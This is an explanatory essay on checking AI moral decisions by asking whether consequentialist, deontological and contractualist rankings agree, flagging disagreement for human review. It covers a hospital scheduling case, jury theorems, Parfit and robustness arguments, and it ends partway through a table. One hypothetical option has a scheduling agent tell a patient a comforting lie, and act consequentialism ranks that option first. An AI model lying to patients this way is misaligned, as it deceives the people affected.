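# Checking AI decisions by asking whether rival ethical frameworks agree

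## What the check is and the ideas it needs

An agreement check tests a moral decision that an AI system is about to make. A model ranks the available options several times, each time under a different ethical framework, meaning a general theory of what makes actions right or wrong. If the rankings agree, the system goes ahead; otherwise, it flags the decision and passes it to a person. The usual frameworks are consequentialism, deontology and contractualism, and a small hospital case shows how they can disagree.

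### The hospital case

A hospital uses an AI agent to schedule appointments. The agent finds that a clerical error gave the last slot before a holiday to the less sick of two patients. It has four options:

- **A**: keep the booking and say nothing.
- **B**: give the slot to the sicker patient and tell the other patient why.
- **C**: give the slot to the sicker patient, but tell the other patient that a system fault was to blame.
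- **D**: keep the booking and report the error to staff.

Ranking these options requires assuming a few facts. Waiting until after the holiday would cause the sicker patient several more days of pain but no lasting harm. The hospital's rule is that slots go by medical need, and the agent has the authority to move a booking. In D, staff who receive the report can't rearrange the day in time, but they can stop the same error from happening again. In C, nobody discovers the lie, and a patient who hears about a system fault takes the news a little better than one who hears the truth. These last two assumptions favor C, and without them the frameworks would disagree much less.

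### Three frameworks and their rankings

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. In its best-known form, act consequentialism, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than any other act available to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the classic utilitarians added hedonism, the claim that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Together, these claims rank the options by their net effect on pleasure and pain. Let *g* be the net relief from moving the slot, which is the pain the sicker patient avoids minus whatever the other patient suffers by waiting. Let *t* be the distress of hearing the truth, *s* the smaller distress of hearing about a system fault, and *r* the modest benefit of staff learning about the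 error. Compared with doing nothing, C is worth *g* − *s*, B is worth *g* − *t*, D is worth *r*, and A is worth zero. The ranking is C, B, D, A as long as *g* − *t* is larger than *r*.

The lie ranks first by only *t* − *s*, which may be tiny, and only on these assumptions. If there were a real chance of discovery, lost trust would count against C. The ranking also depends on the theory of value. A consequentialist who thinks false belief is bad in itself has a reason not to lie even when the lie hurts nobody, and could rank B first on the same facts.

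Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on the most familiar versions, some choices are forbidden however good their effects, and an agent may not make one even to prevent several more of the same kind. If lying to a patient is such a choice, C ranks last, regardless of its effect on anyone's pain. B ranks first because the agent follows the hospital's rule of medical need and tells the truth about it. In D the slot stays with the wrong patient, but the agent admits the error to the people responsible. In A the agent keeps quiet about an error it has a duty to disclose, which is worse than D. A is still better than C if one accepts the common deontological view that strict duties are mostly duties *not* to do things, so that failing to speak is less grave than lying. The ranking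 is B, D, A, C.

The definition alone does not produce that order. This kind of deontology mainly separates what is forbidden from what is permitted, so a full ranking also requires a view about which duties weigh more. A deontologist who regarded the first patient's confirmed booking as a promise might well prefer D to B.

Contractualism here means the theory of the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains how the test works. It compares the objections that individuals could raise on their own behalf, one person at a time, so many small complaints never add up to outweigh a single large one. A reasonable person withdraws an objection after seeing that every alternative would burden somebody else more.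 Objections may also concern things other than well-being, such as being treated with disrespect.

The less sick patient can object to B because they lose the slot. But keeping the slot would put a heavier burden on the sicker patient, so this objection fails and B ranks first. Against C, the less sick patient has the further complaint that the hospital told them a false story. Under D, the sicker patient can complain about days of avoidable pain, though the staff know of the mistake and can answer for it. Under A, the sicker patient has the same pain and nobody answers for it. The ranking B, D, C, A follows if the lie is a weightier complaint than the acknowledged delay, and if delay and silence together are weightier than the lie. The first of these judgements is probably the shakiest in the whole case. If the illness were somewhat worse, C would rank above D.

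| Framework | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | C | B | D | A |
| Deontology | B | D | A | C |
| Contractualism | B | D | C | A |

All three rankings place B above D and D above A. They differ only in where they place option C, the lie.

### The procedure in five steps

1. **Describe the case.** A person, or the agent itself, writes down the facts, the people affected and the options. Every later step works from this description.
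2. **Obtain the rankings.** For each framework a model writes a framework analysis, which assesses the options under that framework alone and ends in a ranking.
3. **Score agreement.** A program compares the rankings. The score can be as crude as whether the first choices match, or it can take in the whole order.
4. **Accept or flag.** If the score passes a threshold that the designers chose beforehand, the agent acts. Otherwise it stops and flags the decision.
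5. **Review.** A person reads the flagged case together with the analyses and decides.

In the hospital example, the frameworks' first choices are C, B and B. If the rule is that all three must match, the agent does nothing yet and refers the case to a manager. The manager can use the rankings to narrow the question. Every framework's first choice gives the slot to the sicker patient, so that part is hardly in doubt. The manager still has to decide whether the hospital may tell the other patient a comforting falsehood.

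This also shows why the phrase "the frameworks agree" is too vague to rely on. A verdict is only a first choice, or a yes or no. All three frameworks give the verdict yes on whether the sicker patient should have the slot, but they split on which of the four options is best. Deontology and contractualism share the verdict B but rank the last two options, A and C, in opposite orders. That difference would matter if both B and D turned out to be impossible, because the agent would then have to choose between silence and the lie.

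Agreement on reasons is different and much rarer. A deontologist favours B because it is truthful and follows the rule of need, while a contractualist favours it because nobody has a strong enough objection to it. Similarly, a classic utilitarian and a deontologist may both condemn breaking a promise, the utilitarian because of the effects on other people and the deontologist because of the promise itself. The check does not require agreement on reasons. If anything, a shared conclusion is more interesting when the reasons differ, since one faulty argument is then less likely to account for all of it.

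### Moral uncertainty and credence

The agent in the hospital might not know how much pain the delay will cause, which is a factual question that a doctor could help answer. It might also not know whether an undiscovered lie is wrong in itself, which no medical fact will settle. This second kind of doubt is moral uncertainty, which means uncertainty about which fundamental moral principles are correct. A credence is the probability that someone assigns to a theory being correct. For example, a person might have a credence of 0.4 in consequentialism, 0.35 in deontology and 0.25 in contractualism.

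Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect what anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this position externalism, because it holds that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on the person's beliefs about them. Elizabeth Harman argues that if those beliefs did matter, ignorance of basic morality would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't. Brian Weatherson objects that someone who hedges between theories cares about doing "the right thing", whatever that is, instead of caring about the people affected. The common reply is that the true principles are hard to identify, and people have to make decisions in the meantime.

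This dispute seems to me a bigger problem for rules that choose an action than for a flag, which is only a rule for when to bring in a person.

The check doesn't need explicit credences. But a designer who lets any one of three frameworks stop a decision treats each of them as too credible to ignore, and every framework left out as if it had no credence. The check also doesn't need choiceworthiness, a number for how good an option is according to one theory. This is an advantage because some theories may not supply such numbers. A Kantian can hold that murder and lying both violate the moral law without having a view on how many times worse murder is.

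### How it differs from asking more models or more people

Comparing frameworks is one of several responses to moral uncertainty. *MET* (2026), a work on multilingual moral reasoning in language models, lets the model choose from several. The model may commit to the single framework that seems most defensible, follow the most probable theory, maximize expected value, or choose the least harmful outcome. It may also compare the conclusions of several frameworks without reducing them to one metric. The agreement check is a form of this last response, with an added rule for what to do when the conclusions differ.

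Asking several models the same question looks similar, but there the model varies and the question stays fixed. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pools the moral judgements of several language models into a collective opinion and tries to bring outlying models closer to it. Agreement of that sort is agreement among models. Five models could all choose B in the hospital case while reasoning as deontologists, and nobody would learn that a consequentialist had grounds for C. In an agreement check the framework varies, and a single model may write all three analyses. (Designers can of course vary both.)

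A public poll is different again because it measures what people currently think. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, contrast systems that learn from people's moral opinions with systems that start from ethical theories. Their example of the former is Delphi, a model that other researchers trained on about 1.7 million items of commonsense moral judgement. Such a system reproduces the errors of common opinion and cannot correct them. A theory also gives an examiner a standard for judging answers. Even when the public is split, the examiner can ask whether an answer is what a utilitarian should say. Takeshita and colleagues built models for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. They then merged the outputs into one score for each option, whereas an agreement check would keep the rankings separate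 and look for conflict.

### Why people propose it

Part of the reason is practical. Models now act as agents, and some already do front-desk work for hospitals. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that Amazon Connect Health can manage incoming patient calls on its own, handling several tasks in one conversation, even outside business hours. Kayser also cites a 2025 survey that put the average wait for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor at 23.5 days across US metropolitan areas, so a misallocated appointment matters. Developers expect moral questions to come up in such work. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model to handle real decisions well under conditions that include moral uncertainty and disagreement.

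The other part is that even specialists don't agree on a single theory. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of 1,741 respondents to a 2020 question about normative ethics, 37.0 percent endorsed virtue ethics, 32.1 percent deontology and 30.6 percent consequentialism, including people who endorsed more than one answer. The shares who endorsed only that answer were 25.0, 19.7 and 21.4 percent. Virtue ethics, the most popular theory in the survey, is not part of the three-framework check. Contractualism was not a listed answer, so the survey gives no comparable figure for it.

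The same philosophers agree more about some cases than about theories. Asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, 63.4 percent favoured switching and 13.3 percent opposed it. No listed theory had nearly that much support, so the people who favoured switching cannot all hold the same theory. When saving the five meant pushing a man off a bridge, 56.0 percent were against it and 22.0 percent were in favour.

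## When agreement between ethical theories counts as evidence

An agreement check relies on the inference that an option is probably right if different ethical theories support it, as when philosophers who hold different theories would all switch the trolley. There are two ways to defend this inference. In the coverage argument, an option that every credible theory ranks first is right whichever of them is true. In the witness argument, the theories are like people who tell the same story without having spoken to each other, so their agreement makes the story more believable. The two arguments need different premises and give different probabilities that the option is right, so a designer who confuses them can easily improve the wrong part of the check.

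### Covering the theories that might be true

The coverage argument has four premises:

1. No two of the listed theories can be true together, and the credences in them total 0.9.
2. Each framework analysis is faithful, so its first choice really is the first choice of the theory it names.
3. Every analysis ranks the same option first.
4. The right option is whichever one the true theory ranks first.

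The previous section assigned credences of 0.4 to consequentialism, 0.35 to deontology and 0.25 to contractualism. Reducing each by a tenth, to leave room for theories nobody has listed, gives 0.36, 0.315 and 0.225. If all three theories favor an option, it is right whichever of the three is true, so the probability that it is right is at least 0.36 + 0.315 + 0.225 = 0.9. The probability could be higher, because some of the unlisted theories, which share the remaining 0.1, may favor the same option.

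The sum doesn't depend on the frameworks being independent, so it would be the same even if deontology and contractualism were nearly identical. It is also informative when the frameworks disagree. In the hospital case, B (the honest reassignment) has a probability of at least 0.54 of being right, and C (the reassignment with a lie) has at least 0.36. On the narrower question of whether the sicker patient should have the slot, the figure is again 0.9.

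*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson 2023) makes a similar point using moral risk, which combines the chance of being morally wrong with what one stands to lose by it. Someone who picks an option that every plausible theory permits takes very little moral risk, even if the option isn't the best one. A theory can permit options other than its first choice. A deontologist might permit both B and D, for example, so a designer who only wants to avoid wrongdoing could accept more decisions than one who requires the theories to share a first choice.

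The first two premises are harder to satisfy than they look. People have credences in families of theories, but an analysis applies only one member of a family. Consequentialists can disagree about the lie in the hospital case, so a classic utilitarian analysis covers only classic utilitarianism's share of the 0.36. Robinson similarly observes, about proposals to build AI on consequentialism, that even if everyone accepted consequentialism, they probably wouldn't accept the same version. Omitting a theory also limits the guarantee. A quarter of the respondents to the PhilPapers question endorsed only virtue ethics. A designer who gave it a credence of 0.25 and didn't consult it could never get a guarantee above 0.75.

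If each analysis has only an 80 percent chance of naming its theory's real first choice, the guarantee drops to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Clustered mistakes don't change that figure, because it is a weighted average. But the 80 percent has to hold *in the cases where the analyses agree*. A model that tends to write its own favorite answer under every heading will produce a lot of agreement when its analyses are unfaithful to the theories, and measurements of how far models converge suggest that this is a real concern.

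### Treating the analyses as witnesses

In an example that leaves out credences, three judges each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the sicker patient should have the slot. The witness argument works only if a correct answer exists, each judge finds it more often than not, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated. In this example, each judge is right 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is correct.

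If three judges answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. They therefore agree in 37 percent of cases, and when they agree they are right 93 percent of the time (0.343 / 0.370). In the other 63 percent of cases they disagree, and the check gives no useful answer.

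The witness argument is related to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Condorcet showed that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* points out that the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems is that one of the two alternatives is objectively correct. Anyone who doubts that moral questions have correct answers can't use the witness argument.

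Independence is the assumption that fails most often. Suppose all three judges repeat the same judgement half the time, and this shared judgement is right 70 percent of the time. The other half of the time, they judge separately as before. They are now unanimous in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 68.5 percent of cases, and both unanimous and right in 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 52.15 percent.

| | Independent judges | One common judgement half the time |
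|---|---|---|
| All three right | 34.3% | 52.15% |
| All three wrong | 2.7% | 16.35% |
| Unanimous | 37% | 68.5% |
| Right when unanimous | 93% | 76% |

The judges agree almost twice as often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence. Someone who tracked only the agreement rate would think the panel had improved.

Surprisingly, when judges sometimes share a common judgement, adding more of them makes their unanimous verdicts less reliable. Five judges who share a judgement half the time are right in only 74 percent of the cases where they are unanimous, down from 76 percent with three judges. Five independent judges would be right in 98.6 percent of such cases. Five people rarely agree independently, so when they are unanimous, a shared judgement is the more likely explanation. With a very large panel of judges who share judgements this often, the figure falls to 70 percent, the same as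 for a single judge.

The 93 percent figure is an average over unanimous yeses and unanimous noes. If yes is the correct answer to only one question in ten, a unanimous yes is right 59 percent of the time, because the other nine questions are all chances for a mistaken yes. Agreement can be stronger evidence when there are more than two options. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, independent judges who all pick the same option are right 99 percent of the time. If one tempting wrong answer, such as a comforting lie, attracts all the errors, the figure returns to 93 percent.

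Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" among voters, and replace Condorcet's theorem with one in which large groups are more reliable than small ones but still fallible. Their 2016 working paper, *Jury Theorems*, adds that independence and competence are in tension. For example, voters who have all read the same newspaper aren't independent, because a misleading article misleads all of them. An analyst can restore independence by holding the article fixed and looking at each question separately. But on questions where the article misleads, the typical voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails.

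### Which argument a check relies on

The procedure from the previous section relies mainly on coverage. A framework analysis is a conditional statement that if a theory is true, the options rank in a certain order. A deontological analysis of the hospital case is useful when someone has a fair amount of credence in deontology. It isn't testimony that B is right, just as calculating the effects of a flat tax isn't testimony in favor of one.

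The difference matters in practice when a designer can add one more framework. The coverage argument supports adding the omitted theory with the most credence, even if it resembles one already on the list. The witness argument supports adding the theory whose mistakes are most likely to differ from the others', whether or not anybody believes it, as long as it tends to get the right answer.

That last condition, that a false theory tends to get the right answer, is strange. If deontology is false, there is no obvious reason for a deontological analysis to be right 70 percent of the time. The most plausible explanation is that philosophers test theories against cases they feel sure about, and revise or abandon a theory when it gives an intolerable answer. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) accepts this test for his own theory, which people could justifiably reject if its implications conflicted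 too often with their intuitions. Theories that survive this process will mostly give sensible answers whether or not they are true.

The theories have all been revised to fit much the same intuitions. This makes them more competent but also makes them agree, a tension that Dietrich and Spiekermann found among voters. When three frameworks all condemn breaking a promise for fun, their agreement should count roughly once, because each had to give that verdict to be taken seriously. If the intuition behind the verdict is sound, so is the verdict, but the theories have added little support. Agreement ought to be worth more in unfamiliar cases that nobody had in mind when revising the theories. Some decisions by AI agents may be like that, though most of the appointment desk's decisions probably aren't.

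The witness argument can properly be used within the check to test premise 2. Some answers about what deontology implies for the hospital are better than others, so when several analysts work out the answer separately, their agreement is evidence that it is right. Agreement among three copies of one model doesn't count in the same way, because the copies are not independent of one another.

### If the theories converge anyway

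So far the frameworks have been rivals that happen to agree on some cases. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes appeared in 2011, that the best versions of three traditions agree on all of them. Baumann (2021), in *In Search of the Trinity*, sets out the steps:

1. The best version of Kantian ethics tells people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will.
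2. The best version of rule consequentialism tells people to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
3. Everyone has impartial reasons to want things to go best, and reasons of a partial kind, such as concern for oneself or one's friends, don't outweigh them. So the principles that everyone could rationally will are the ones that make things go best.
4. Very probably, these are also the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the contractualist test.

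Parfit compared the three traditions to climbers going up different sides of one mountain. He combined them into the Triple Theory, which holds that an act is wrong just when it breaks a principle that passes all three traditions' tests.

Step 3 has drawn much criticism, including from Michael Otsuka and Kieran Setiya, because many people think that a parent may rationally refuse to will a principle that sacrifices their child. Other critics doubt that the theories Parfit reconciles are really the rival theories he says they are. Scanlon, whose contractualism is one of the three, objects that Kant worked from rationality to reasons, whereas Parfit's Kantian starts with reasons and defines rational willing in terms of them. Mark Schroeder, reviewing *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes the point by contrasting Parfit with the Victorian philosopher Henry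 Sidgwick, who tried to show that intuitionists, reasoning entirely from their own principles, must end up as utilitarians. Parfit's argument, by contrast, needs background assumptions about reasons that he defends on neither Kantian nor consequentialist grounds. Schroeder argues that if Kantians reject those assumptions, it overstates the result to say that no deep disagreement remains.

Parfit is open about the revisions. In the later replies he gives up Kant's appeal to maxims that cover whole policies, and asks what all people could rationally will together instead of what each could will. He also wants Scanlon to drop the rule against adding up complaints. Suppose doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or a thousand people five more years each. Under Scanlon's rule, they should help the one person, who has the largest individual claim. Parfit thinks the thousand could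 reasonably object that they lose 5,000 years between them. He likens such changes to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew, and insists that what remains is still Kant's view.

Revising ethical theories to make them agree weakens their agreement as evidence. McNaughton and Rawling (2014) argue in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that the further Parfit moves from the usual versions of the theories, the less their agreement supports them, because theories will agree once somebody has modified them to do so. They also doubt that he has modified them enough. According to Constantine Sandis's review in Times Higher Education, *On What Matters, Volumes I and II*, Parfit allows that the three parts of the Triple Theory may sometimes conflict, but takes this only as a reason to keep revising. If every conflict leads to another revision, the theories are almost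 guaranteed to converge in the end, so their convergence gives an outsider little evidence.

The objection applies to agreement checks because whoever writes the instructions for each framework also chooses which version of it to use. The hospital case used act consequentialism, which isn't one of Parfit's three. A *rule* consequentialist would ask what would happen if everyone accepted that hospitals may tell patients comforting falsehoods. Patients would presumably stop believing what hospitals told them, so B would replace the lie as the top choice. All three frameworks would then pick B and the flag would disappear, although the facts of the case hadn't changed.

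But if Parfit is right and a designer uses his versions of the theories, the second and third analyses add no evidence about the option itself. Anyone who knows that the theories always coincide can claim the full 0.9 after one faithful analysis. Any disagreement between the analyses would mean that at least one was unfaithful, because the frameworks themselves would never conflict. The check would still catch slips in the model's reasoning, just as adding a column of figures again in reverse order catches slips in arithmetic, but it would no longer identify the morally difficult cases.

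Baumann adds a dilemma about what remains if the theories converge. There may be three theories that agree about which acts are wrong but disagree about why. No thought experiment could then decide between them, since they would all give the same answer, and Baumann argues that someone with Parfit's strict views about disagreement should believe none of the three. Or only the Triple Theory may remain. But Parfit says that this theory isn't consequentialist in its explanation of why people should follow the principles, so consequentialists would have lost the argument rather than been reconciled with their rivals. The check would also have only one theory to consult, so there would be no agreement between theories to count as evidence.

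A designer who only needs to know what the agent should do can leave open the question of why it should do it. Baumann replies that people who have no idea why an act is right should wonder how they can be so sure that it is. That seems too strong for ordinary cases. People knew that gratuitous cruelty was wrong long before anyone had a theory of why, and most people still don't have one.

### Agreement among models that are all false

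Philosophers of science have argued about a similar inference since 1966, when the biologist Richard Levins defended the use of crude mathematical models for complicated populations. Every such model leaves things out, so a prediction may come from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they gave similar results, he called the result a robust theorem, meaning that it doesn't depend much on the details of any one model. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurement and perception, where something that shows up through several independent means is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

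Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 by separating three situations. If biologists know that one of their models is true but not which, a prediction they all share must be true. If they know that all the models are false, it isn't clear why a shared prediction should be more credible than the models. If they don't know whether any of the models is true, the agreement may reflect an assumption the models share. Orzack and Sober concluded that robustness would be an odd, non-empirical form of confirmation, since nobody has made a new observation.

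When one of the models is true, the argument from their agreement is the coverage argument with a credence of 1 instead of 0.9. It is trivially valid, because a disjunction of theories implies anything that every one of them implies. Someone who thinks that all the standard ethical theories are false but useful is in the same position as the biologist with false models, and has to rely on the witness argument instead. Hudson makes a related distinction between convergence arguments that depend on conditional independence and those that depend on the intersection of independent lies, and discusses Condorcet's theorem and scientific robustness together. According to Harris, philosophers still dispute both what Levins's sentence means and whether there is any truth in it.

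Levins chose the common assumption on purpose, but in an agreement check one can slip in unnoticed because all the analyses start from the same description of the case. The hospital description, for example, states that the agent has the authority to move a booking. If the agent lacks that authority, the verdict that it should give the slot to the sicker patient may be wrong under all three frameworks, and adding a fourth wouldn't reveal the mistake. Testing how far the verdict depends on that fact requires changing the fact in the description, not just the theories applied to it.

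### When the option that every theory prefers loses

Even when every theory prefers one option to another, a sensible way of combining the theories may not. Szabo and Modgil (2025) prove in *Accounting for Context* that this can happen when the circumstances affect how far an agent should trust each theory. Such a result violates what economists call the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to preserve unanimous preferences.

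In one example, a small firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts, and another contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can deal with the fire in only one room. It consults two ethical theories. Under act utilitarianism, it calculates the consequences of each choice. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows established rules where they exist and calculates consequences only where they don't. A rule about saving lives covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin.

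The left room scores higher than the right under both theories, by 1 to 0 under act utilitarianism and by 4 to 3 under two-level utilitarianism. The starting credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. FROBO multiplies each score by the credence in its theory and adds up the results for each room, a method known as maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The total is 2.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right.

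FROBO has little computing power or time, which makes its calculations unreliable but doesn't affect its rules. Szabo and Modgil represent this context with a factor of 0.1 where a theory had to calculate and a factor of 1 where it applied a rule. For each room, they multiply each theory's credence by its factor, then rescale the credences to add up to 1.

- For the left room, both theories had to calculate. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, as before.
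- For the right room, only act utilitarianism had to calculate. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarian score | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credences | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The right room wins, although neither theory prefers it. Szabo and Modgil describe this as a variation on Simpson's paradox, in which pooling several groups reverses a pattern that holds within every one of them. The standard illustration, though an imperfect one, is admission to the University of California, Berkeley. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments but the lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Here, the theories correspond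 to the departments. Act utilitarianism gives low scores and two-level utilitarianism gives high ones. The left room gets most of its weight from act utilitarianism, while the right room gets nearly all of its weight from two-level utilitarianism. The proof shows that a reversal is possible whenever some theory's score for the less preferred option is higher than another theory's score for the preferred one, as 3 is higher than 1 here.

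The reversal depends on where the zero of the scores is set. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level scores, they become 1 and 0. The left room still scores higher under that theory, by the same margin, but the weighted totals are now 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, and the reversal is gone. With ordinary credences, such a shift never matters, because it changes every option's total by the same amount. With a separate set of credences for each room, it can change the outcome, and few theories specify where their zero should be. It's also hard to see how a theory could have one probability of being true for the left room and another for the right. Szabo and Modgil can partly answer this, since their credences stand for the share of people who support a theory, and they don't claim that agents ought to adjust credences in this way.

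Even so, the robot has a real problem. Both theories prefer the insulin only because of a single hurried forecast that the blockade will last. In the original version of the story, a more thorough analysis would have predicted that it would end fairly soon. A check that compared only the two rankings would find that they agree and send the robot to the left. To catch the problem, the check would need each analysis to include a list of the estimates its ranking depends on, and it would have to flag a unanimous result when all the analyses depend on the same doubtful estimate.

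### Three responses to moral disagreement

When the frameworks disagree, or when people do, the decision needs some other basis. Robinson distinguishes three kinds of response to this problem, and imagines an all-purpose AI that must make decisions for people with conflicting moral views. For instance, some think a seatbelt law is morally required because it saves lives, while others find it repugnant because it limits freedom.

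- A **moral solution** applies a theory or a set of principles and largely ignores the details of who disagrees with whom. The principles may be ones that people already share, such as human rights, or ones that they would accept under fair conditions.
- A **compromise solution** takes people's views as inputs to a fair procedure, such as a vote. In the seatbelt case it might produce a small fine.
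- An **epistemic solution** treats the disagreement as evidence about what is morally true. The AI spreads its credence over the competing views and then hedges.

Both arguments for the agreement check are epistemic, since each ends in a probability that an option is right. The check also resembles a moral solution that looks for common ground. Robinson thinks looking for common ground is only a sensible first step, because some disagreement nearly always remains and needs another method. In an agreement check, a person handles the remaining disagreement. The check doesn't provide compromise, since three theories can agree on a decision that most of the patients in the hospital would vote against. Robinson notes that popular opinion could be as poor a guide to morality as folk physics is to physics, but people who have to live with a decision may care about having had a say in it.

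Robinson doesn't choose between compromise and epistemic solutions. Every design includes contentious moral choices that somebody has to make without certainty or full agreement, and Robinson advises making them in whatever way carries the least moral risk. Those choices include using three frameworks and accepting 0.9 as good enough. Moral risk includes the stakes, so 0.9 can be acceptable in one case and reckless in another. If the agent moves an appointment and one of the omitted theories turns out to be true, a patient has waited a few days too long. If the decision is whether to withdraw someone's treatment, an omitted theory may count withdrawal as killing, and agreement among the three chosen frameworks gives no information about how bad that would be.

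## Choosing the frameworks and describing the options

Before a model ranks the options, the designer has to write down which version of each theory to apply and which options, people and facts to include in the case. Any of these choices can create or remove a disagreement between the theories. If the designer leaves them vague, what gets flagged will depend on how the model fills the gaps.

### Which version of each theory

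The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross imagined someone who could produce 1,000 units of good by keeping a promise, or 1,001 by breaking it. The reference entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* retells the case using Ted, who has promised to help Ed with his harvest but would do slightly more good by helping Belinda, to whom he has promised nothing. Ross was arguing against G. E. Moore's consequentialism, which tells people to produce as much good as possible and doesn't limit the good to pleasure. On this view, Ted should break his promise to gain one extra unit of good, a conclusion Ross thought common sense would reject.

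A consequentialist can avoid that result. Orsi (2012) points out in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts* that someone who thinks breaking a promise is bad in itself has to subtract that badness from the total. If the badness is five units, helping Belinda produces only 996, and Ted should help Ed.

Deontology also has different versions. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross attributes to Kant the view that one may never break a promise to relieve distress. Ross himself recognized several basic duties, which he called *prima facie* duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others and not injuring them. He thought any of them could give way to a weightier one. For example, he would break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if doing so allowed him to prevent a serious accident.

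| | Ted's harvest (one extra unit of good) | Trivial promise against a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's consequentialism | Break | Break |
| Consequentialism that counts promise-breaking as bad | Keep | Break |
| Kant, as Ross reads him | Keep | Keep |
| Ross's plural duties | Keep | Break |

A designer could describe each of these four pairs as "consequentialism and deontology", but the check would flag different cases depending on the pair. Moore and Kant disagree about both the harvest and the accident, so a check that paired them would flag both. Moore and Ross disagree only about the harvest, and the revised consequentialism and Kant disagree only about the accident. The revised consequentialism and Ross agree about both cases, so pairing them would flag neither.

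Ross's version is closer to what most people believe, but it gives a model more freedom. He offers no formula for weighing duties and says that people must study the situation until they form a considered opinion. A model that is already biased toward an option can probably find a weighting of the duties that supports it. Kant's version leaves less room for this but gives some verdicts that few people accept.

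A one-paragraph definition of a theory may not be enough to determine which option it favors. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gives models a written definition of each theory they must apply. Its definition of Bentham's act utilitarianism allows well-being to mean happiness, satisfied preferences, met needs or some other benefit. In the hospital case, C, the reassignment with a lie, is the better option if well-being means happiness, but B could be better if it means satisfied preferences and the less sick patient would rather know the truth. The benchmark's definition of Kantian ethics lists legal duties, duties of self-perfection and a duty to promote other people's happiness, but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

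Contract theories differ over who gets a say. In David Gauthier's version, moral rules are those that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a bargain that benefits each of them. Gauthier's bargainers would presumably want promises to be reliable, so Ted should still help Ed. Gauthier's theory diverges from Scanlon's when some of those affected have nothing to bargain with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* gives the example of a power plant that will leak radiation in the future. Its future victims could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the plant, so they have a complaint under Scanlon's theory. But they can't do anything for people alive today, so they have no place in Gauthier's bargain.

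Even "Scanlon's contractualism" isn't fully specific. According to Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, Scanlon later wrote that he was least satisfied with the part of his book about adding up complaints. One alternative is limited aggregation, described by Kowalczyk in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, which adds up harms only if they are close enough in size. Saving many people's arms could then outweigh saving one life, but saving any number of fingers could not. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, allowed that developing a specific theory of this kind may have been a mistake.

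### How many frameworks, and which

*MoReBench* uses five theories, with 30 scenarios for each. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen "subtheories", five for each of three schools.

| School | Aijaz and colleagues | *MoReBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Act, rule, preference and negative utilitarianism; ethical egoism | Bentham's act utilitarianism |
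| Deontology | Kant; Ross; divine command; rights; contractualism | Kant |
| Virtue ethics | Aristotelian, Stoic, Confucian and Thomistic ethics; ethics of care | Aristotle |
| Contract theories | (under deontology) | Scanlon; Gauthier |

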